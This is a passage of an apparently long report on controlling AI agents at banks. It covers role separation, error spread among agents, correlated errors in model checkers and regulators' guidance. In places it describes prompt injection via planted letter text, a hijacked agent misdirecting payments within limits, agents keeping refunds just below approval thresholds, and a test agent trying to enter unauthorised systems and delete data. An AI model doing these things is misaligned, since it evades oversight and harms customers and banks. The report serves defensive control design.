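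Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly quoted prices from test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the 2012 loss, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

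A language-model agent works far more slowly than Knight's program, though running hundreds of copies narrows the gap. Its faults may also be harder to diagnose. Knight's engineers could in principle have found the server with the wrong code, but an agent that has misunderstood a policy may have no faulty line of code to find. This is a reason to stop an agent before investigating.

### One agent's error becomes another's input

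Knight's loss came from one program with too much power, but an agent with no execution rights can also cause a wrong payment if other agents act on what it reports. For example, the observer at the payment-exceptions desk might misread a reference and report that the bank has charged a customer twice. The recommender would then draft an apology and the executor would pay a refund, both relying on the report without looking at the evidence themselves.

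An action check that looks up the charge in the ledger would stop this refund. The check is less useful when no ledger contains the answer, such as when a news screener mixes up two people with the same name. If the recommender then proposes closing the client's account, the two agents appear to the reviewer to agree. Goss and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale, in which an agent that vets new customers learns a false rule and passes it to the agents that look for money laundering.

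Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far such an error can spread. They planted a single false claim in groups of agents and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent repeated the claim or relied on it. When one central agent linked the others, all of them eventually adopted the claim. Adoption reached 92% in a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, and 98% when all the agents could talk to each other. In a model fitted to the results, an agent that had adopted the claim dropped it in at most 2.5% of rounds. A payment desk is also a chain, though its agents can consult the bank's records, which should limit the spread.

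Xie and colleagues then added software that traces each claim back to its origin as agents exchange messages. It prevented the false claim from taking over in at least 89% of runs. A bank can get some of the same benefit if each agent passes on its conclusion with a reference to the record it relied on, such as a transaction number, and the next agent opens that record.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Every team had the same tools, instructions and computing budget as the single agent. The researchers, most of them at Google, measured how much each structure multiplied the errors in the agents' intermediate steps, taking a single agent as 1:

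| Structure | Errors compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Agents work separately and the system merges their results | 17.2 times |
| Agents talk to each other | 7.8 times |
| A coordinator, and agents also talk to each other | 5.1 times |
| A coordinator checks the agents' work | 4.4 times |

The figure of 17.2 needs some care because error multiplication no longer predicted whether a team completed its task once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other team features, such as efficiency. Many intermediate errors evidently do not affect the result. The ranking is still useful to a bank because it suggests that a checkpoint between agents lets fewer errors through.

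A central agent made things worse in one experiment and better in the other, probably because the coordinators in the Google study checked the work before combining it. A central agent that only relays messages spreads an error to all the other agents at once.

Splitting the work can also make the results worse. In the same study, teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. A payment correction is more like the planning tasks. A bank that separates the roles for safety should therefore measure whether the work gets worse, and should not add more agents than the separation needs.

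A bank could put its checkpoints at the agents most likely to pass on mistakes, which it could identify using the approach in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026). Yu, Lu and colleagues measured how each agent responds to faulty input and used the results to predict how badly errors would spread through the whole system. Across three base models, six workflows and ten types of task, the predicted order of vulnerability had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual order, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

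### Small permitted actions that add up

Every payment an agent makes can be within the rules while the total is badly wrong. In an example from *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved the original recipient and one alternative for each payment, but at most one of the four may switch to its alternative. A manager later decides to switch the payment of 12. The payments fall due before the payment system can confirm that decision, so the system would accept either recipient.

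A hijacked agent can exploit this gap, and how much it can misdirect depends on the type of limit:

| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | What the hijacked agent does | Sent to the wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | Pays the 12 to the original recipient and all three 4s to alternatives | 24 |
| One payment | Pays the 12 to the original recipient and one of the 4s to its alternative | 16 |

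The cap on the amount must be at least 12 because the correct plan needs 12, but this also allows three wrong payments of 4, and the agent misdirects everything. Limiting the number of payments prevents that. Zheng and colleagues prove that no limit can do better than 16 here without new information. Switching one of the 4s gives a plan that the payer also approved, so the system cannot distinguish the switch from an honest instruction.

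The gain was smaller in more ordinary cases than in the four-payment example, which is the most favourable one possible for its size. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, of which a quarter could switch, the limit on number cut the worst case by 16% to 17% on one set of amounts and by 10% to 12.5% on another. On a third set, where only one payment in each batch could change, the reduction was under 3%. Checking the current instruction before paying reduces the wrong total to zero, so the bank should delay any payment that can wait an hour for that check.

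Agents can also avoid approval limits by keeping payments small. Goss and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could learn to keep each step just below the sum that needs a person's approval, without anyone telling them to avoid the control. They call this "approval-threshold arbitrage" and describe it as a risk, but cite no bank where it has happened. It is plausible if managers reward agents for speed, since with a €200 limit a refund of €199 goes through at once and one of €201 waits in a queue. A bank can check for this by plotting refunds by size, because a cluster just under €200 would be hard to explain otherwise. It should also add up payments by customer and by recipient across all its agents.

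### Three roles that share one login

If developers gave the observer, recommender and executor different names and instructions but connected all three through one shared login to save time, the ledger would accept a payment from any of them. Text planted in a letter the observer reads could then make it send a payment.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such gaps by working out, for each outcome that matters, the smallest group of people or agents that can bring it about. In its example, a case handler at a bank compensates customers. If the handler has no access to payments, nobody can pay. If the handler can pay directly, the smallest group is one. If a separate reviewer has to approve, it is two, and only this arrangement separates the duties. With a shared login, the smallest group is still one, but any of three agents can now pay alone. Adding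 agents has made the bank less safe, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of the three.

Chen, Jing and colleagues applied the method to three AI coding tools, with a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading stored passwords. One tool, OpenCode, has a Build mode for making changes and a Plan mode for working out what to do. Plan blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the command line open, so an agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes in either mode without anyone's help. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the command line, and there the number of outcomes an agent could achieve fell from 552 to 76.

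In OpenAI's Codex, the mode with full access could achieve all 599 outcomes and the modes with approval could achieve 597, but with approval, 279 of the outcomes needed a second participant. A bank that only lists what its agents can do would miss this difference. For each serious action, such as paying a new recipient or closing an alert, the bank should also check whether any agent can do it alone by any route.

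### A checker that makes the same mistakes

Human review is slow, so banks will be tempted to have a second agent approve the first one's work. How much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the maker and the checker each err in 2% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err in 2% of 2%, or 0.04% of cases. If the checker shares half of the maker's errors, both err in about 1%. In general, the chance is

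p × (s + (1 − s) × p)

where p is the error rate of each and s the share of the maker's errors that the checker is certain to repeat.

| Share of errors in common | Both wrong | Wrong actions approved per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 4 |
| A tenth | 0.24% | 24 |
| Half | 1.02% | 102 |
| All | 2% | 200 |

Even a small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit. A bank that assumes errors are independent would expect 4 bad approvals, but it would get about 100 if half of the errors overlap.

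The evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, where random choice would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a bank that wants to pair the two best models available.

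Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel of models could make up for this. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 items φ was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 votes. No number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

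Adding models hardly helped. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models on similar tasks were still worth only about two votes by the same kind of measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones helped a little, raising accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

People often disagree about how two sentences relate, so these tasks may exaggerate the problem for a bank, where many questions have a definite answer. But the pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify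 which one.

Adding more checks also helps less when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Jiangang Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, simulated answers that had to pass several checks in a row. Half of the answers were wrong, each check on its own missed 30% of the wrong ones, and the checks' mistakes were moderately correlated. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks' mistakes were independent. The errors that survive the first checks are the ones the checkers are prone to miss, so later checks catch a smaller share of them.

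The worst case seems to be a model that reviews its own work. Jiangang Han cites a study of 14 open models in which 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its self-check, although the same models caught those errors when they were presented as someone else's. At that rate, self-checking would reduce a 2% error rate only to about 1.3%. The finding also suggests that giving the checker the case without the maker's assessment would partly help.

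*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the same recommendation for software written by agents. A checker that reads the maker's explanation can inherit the maker's misunderstanding, and then both agree on a wrong answer. Two copies of one model may share some errors even when neither sees the other's work, because they learned from the same data. It is still unclear how much separating them helps.

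Models also tend to favour answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments in which a model from one of four open-model families chose between two answers. Each family picked its own answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other families did. Reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict in 55% of the pairs, which casts doubt on the models' reliability as checkers.

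*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) found more encouraging results with agents doing hospital work under fixed rules, where adding a model as a checker cut errors by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points. One of the agents ran on the same model as its checker. The researchers replaced that checker with a larger model from another company and found no sign that sharing a model had done much harm. But they had only 48 scenarios and ran the new checker once, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

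A second model can therefore be a useful filter, particularly if it comes from another company and sees only the original records, but it is a poor reason to remove the clerk or raise the limits. A ledger lookup or a phone call to the customer is more useful than a third model because it brings in information that none of the models had.

### Evidence on the losses avoided

No published study appears to measure how much money a bank has saved by separating its agents' roles. The closest is *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents with wide system privileges on 313 cases outside banking. The failure rate fell from 98.3% when the agent acted directly to 7.7% with the full set of controls. Those controls also included an isolated environment and checks on files, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to separation of duties.

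The controls wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 legitimate requests a day would leave staff about 111 cases to sort out. The researchers also found four faults in their own implementation, all by measuring it rather than reviewing the design. Two did not show up in the overall figures, which is a good reason to examine individual failures as well as averages.

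A bank could produce the missing evidence without risking money by replaying a month of old cases in a copy of its systems, with planted errors and hidden instructions mixed in. It would run the cases once with a single agent that holds every power and once with separate roles. It could then estimate what the separation is worth by taking the difference in wrong payments between the two runs and subtracting the extra staff time and delay. Banks with a trial stage for new agents already have most of the cases they would need.

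## What supervisors ask of banks

Supervisors have published a good deal about AI agents, but most of it is non-binding guidance to match the strength of controls to what an agent can do and how much harm it could cause. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which creates legal duties for lenders that use AI to judge whether a person can repay a loan.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

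The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026, four months after the draft. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across the whole firm and eight on managing each use of it. The FSB has no power over individual banks, and it accepts lighter controls for small firms and low-risk uses. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no right to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

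The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. According to CNA, it now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The Greek news site Infocom reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on the task's risk and importance to the firm, the AI's autonomy and complexity, and how well staff can explain the AI's behaviour. At the payment-exceptions desk, the triggers might be a new payee, a sum above €200 or a missing record.

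The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gave more detailed examples. For agents that handle customers' money, it listed human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and audit trails of every transaction. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out each payment. A bank that adopted this restriction could not use agents as payment executors, only as recommenders. The FSB presented the restriction as one of several optional measures.

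The draft also applied least privilege to agents and any sub-agents they use, and advised firms to have AI systems monitored by staff who had not built them. It advised firms to watch for agents that query databases or read customer records more widely than their task requires, which applies to observers too. For example, an agent that is supposed to summarise one complaint might open other customers' files.

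The practices are voluntary, but according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, the FSB's draft called on boards and senior management to draw on it when they consider strategy, new technology and risk.

### The United States

US regulators left agents out of their main guidance on models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011 with a new text (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

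The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. It can therefore cover only part of a process. If a classifier scores accounts for fraud and an agent reads the scores and drafts cases for staff, the guidance covers the classifier but not the agent. It also doesn't cover a typical action check, because the definition excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it.

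Banks could misread this gap. In *Response to Consultation*, an individual's reply to the FSB, Ekrem N warned that firms may treat the scope of a supervisory text as the limit of what supervisors expect, and gave SR 26-2 as the clearest current example. A bank might decide that its fraud score needs validation but that the agent acting on the score needs no checks, although the agent could do more harm.

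The regulators recognise the problem. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants to know whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future". Bowman also chairs the FSB committee that received the consultation responses. In April the three agencies announced plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

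On 4 November the OCC published its first AI guide for the examiners who inspect banks. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), says the guide is meant to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" in ordinary business. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains that the US executive branch has used this term in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in September, so it covers even a tool that helps staff draft memos.

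The OCC grades uses of AI by what the system can do rather than how sophisticated it is, much like the three roles. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors examiners may consider, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how autonomous the system is, what permissions it has and how sensitive its data are. The lowest of the four illustrative tiers covers tools under full human control that touch no sensitive data. The highest covers partly or fully autonomous uses with a large effect on consumers or finances, such as payment agents and instant credit decisions. Examiners may also look closely at systems that release holds on suspicious payments.

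An observer at the payment-exceptions desk would not qualify for the lowest tier, because it reads customers' payments. A recommender's tier depends on how well a person reviews its proposals. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC wants a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does. A person who only clicks a button may not count as a reviewer. For a clerk who checks 111 proposals a day, capacity is probably the hardest of these to demonstrate.

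The guide has six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. For the refund agent, an examiner might ask what the agent may refund, how much the bank could lose on a bad day, which software enforces the €5,000 limit, who watches the agent, how staff would cope without it and what tests show that all this still works. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the OCC doubts one-off validation is enough for systems whose behaviour changes with new prompts or vendors' updates. It also singles out prompt injection as a danger for agents that hold sensitive information or can execute transactions.

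None of this creates new rules. Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the guide. But examiners will apply it through existing rules on operational risk, consumer protection and vendors, some of which are binding. An examiner who finds a payment agent with no working limits can object without citing an AI rule.

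### Singapore, the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering AI agents as well as other AI. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI and grade each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the bank relies on it. The grade would determine controls such as testing and human oversight. Breaching MAS guidelines does not carry the penalties that breaking a law does, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it judges the firm's overall risk. SAFR, MAS's design for checking actions, is separate from the guidelines and purely technical.

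The EU AI Act (2024) is law, and breaking the duties described here can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act classes AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Under Article 14, developers must build such a system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, a bank using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

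These duties do not apply to refund agents or to agents that assess only companies. They may not apply to an observer in consumer lending either, because the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and describes their spending probably does. The same oversight duty applies to recommenders and executors that assess a person's credit, although EU data-protection law separately restricts decisions made without any human involvement.

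According to Mondaq (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority added a section on frontier AI, the most advanced models, to its operational resilience web page in June 2026. That page is about keeping firms' services running and does not set out what a bank's own agents may do. UK supervisors otherwise rely mainly on rules that predate agents, such as the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a bank.

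The supervisors grade uses of AI by their consequences and autonomy, so a bank has to work out for itself where each role falls. A reasonable reading is:

| Text | Binding on banks? | Observer | Recommender | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | No | Fewest controls, but monitoring of which records it reads | Review by people able and willing to object | Closest oversight, with triggers for asking a person |
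| US model-risk guidance | No | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| OCC examiners' guide | No | Lowest tier only without sensitive data | Depends on how real the review is | Highest tier if it pays or decides credit alone |
| MAS guidelines | Not law, but MAS considers them | Graded by impact, complexity and reliance | Same | Same, usually with a higher grade |
| EU AI Act, consumer credit only | Yes, from December 2027 | Possibly exempt | Human oversight duty | Same duty |

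### Whether to manage agents like employees

The FSB's June draft used the phrase "synthetic employees" in the last of 12 steps, but the FSB has since dropped it. In its *Response to Consultation*, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls for agents resemble those for staff, such as giving each one an individual identifier. But it wanted firms to drop the comparison and concentrate on being able to trace and constrain what an agent does. CNA reports that the FSB cited feedback on the draft among its reasons for strengthening the advice on agents, so objections like this one may have had some effect.

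Comparing agents to employees has practical advantages. BNY already gives its digital employees supervisors, and at least one of these digital employees has its own login. Banks have well-tried procedures for staff who join, change jobs or leave, and these could catch a common problem in software projects, where a login stays active long after the project has ended. Managers also understand the comparison without training, and it reminds them that somebody has to look at the agent's work.

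Many staff controls work less well for agents because they depend on facts about people. Suppose a junior clerk may release payments of up to £1,000 each and handles 50 a day. She can release at most £50,000 a day, but an agent with the same limit that handles 5,000 a day can release £5 million. The limit was safe for the clerk because she worked slowly. A clerk told to clear the complaints queue by Friday also knows not to close the complaints unread. In its replacement wording, the FSB warns that an agent may not understand a goal that way. Agents can also change with each new tool or prompt, as the FSB notes in a passage that PYMNTS quotes, so a yearly appraisal would come too late.

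Treating agents as ordinary software is no better. JPMorgan Chase points out that an agent is more than a service account, a login that a program uses to run fixed instructions, because the agent chooses which tools to use. The bank distinguishes agents with their own identity, agents that act for a particular person and agents with privileged access to systems. An agent acting for a clerk, for example, raises the question of whose authority it used, which does not come up with an overnight batch program.

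A bank can keep the useful staff procedures without comparing agents to employees by asking whether each control would still work if the agent ignored its instructions. A cancelled login or a payment limit enforced by the bank's software would still work, but a supervisor's feedback or a written code of conduct would not.

### People or software as the main safeguard

The FSB's final guidance emphasises human oversight. JPMorgan Chase would put more emphasis on software that authorises each action just before it takes effect. The bank argues that controls applied before launch can miss a dangerous action, because an agent may decide what to do only while it is running. It says the software should check the requested action, the circumstances, the authority behind it and the supporting evidence, as well as the agent's identity.

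The bank calls human approval an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. It proposes that firms sort actions into those they prohibit, those that need one or two people's approval and those that need additional controls. But it thinks human review has practical limits, especially when several agents work together. Suppose a group of agents handles 300 cases a day and makes 40 tool calls on each. A person who spent ten seconds checking each call would need more than 33 hours to check one day's 12,000 calls.

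The two also differed over what to do when a model produces something it should not. One step in the draft required a human to intervene when a language model starts generating offensive or illegal text. JPMorgan Chase replied that effective oversight need not always mean intervening in real time, and listed automated monitoring, sampling and review afterwards among the alternatives. A filter can block a chat assistant's insulting message to a customer faster than a member of staff can, especially at night.

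Human approval is useful because software will pass a refund that satisfies every limit even if the customer does not deserve it. But the experiment in which people allowed 40% of an agent's overreaching actions suggests that human approval is also fallible. The two safeguards fail in different ways, so a bank that can afford both should use software to decide what an agent may do and a person to decide whether a costly action is right.

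The two positions are closer than their emphasis suggests, because the FSB's draft also included technical limits on agents. They still differ on the large middle group of actions, which are too numerous for people to approve and too important to ignore. Software has to do most of the work of controlling these actions, with people checking samples and exceptions. The OCC's guide allows for this approach. It distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who monitors an independent system and can step in, and it bases the choice on the consequences, the system's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the action.

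Respondents also argued about how specific the guidance should be. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep its practices principles-based and to prevent them and the case studies from becoming prescriptive rules. JPMorgan Chase also preferred illustrative practices to fixed technical requirements, because many controls for agents are new and some depend on what vendors provide. Their argument is fair, but banks also save money when supervisors let them choose their own controls. A supervisor could avoid both problems by asking for a result, such as a payment limit that holds even when the model issues a larger payment, and letting the bank choose the technology.

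### Who answers when an agent errs

When a bank's own agent makes a mistake, the bank answers to the customer and the supervisor. The OCC says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. If a chat assistant tells a customer that an overdraft costs £5 and the bank then charges £25, the wrong answer may, depending on the circumstances, breach consumer law just as it would if an employee had given it. The OCC identifies invented fees, interest rates and account details as sources of liability, and encourages banks to verify such statements in higher-impact cases and correct errors promptly. But when the agent is the customer's own, several US banks have written terms that put the risk on the customer.

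JPMorgan Chase separates accountability from oversight internally. An identifiable person is accountable for the system, its approved use, its controls and its important decisions. Oversight means monitoring and intervening, and software can do some of it. In its draft, the FSB also held that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. It recommended recording who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, since the people often change between design and daily use.

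Assigning responsibility fairly matters most for recommenders, because the clerk who approved a bad payment is the easiest person to blame. If she had the right information and enough time, it is fair to hold her responsible. If her screen hid the source of the account number, or her manager gave her a case every three minutes all day, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping records of who authorised each important action, the limits on that authority, and how it passed from one agent to another. An investigator could then, for example, trace a wrong refund through three agents to the person who set the limit.

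Many banks buy their models and agents from vendors, which complicates this. The OCC's guide directs examiners to check whether contracts establish who is responsible for a model's errors, whether the vendor must give notice of important changes, and whether the bank can test, restrict or switch off the product. A vendor can add an agent to software that the bank bought years ago, and the bank may not notice that a tool for reading invoices can now also pay them. JPMorgan Chase wants policymakers to set minimum controls and transparency for vendors as well, because banks cannot test systems they cannot inspect. A good contract may let the bank recover its loss from the vendor, but the customer will still claim the money from the bank.
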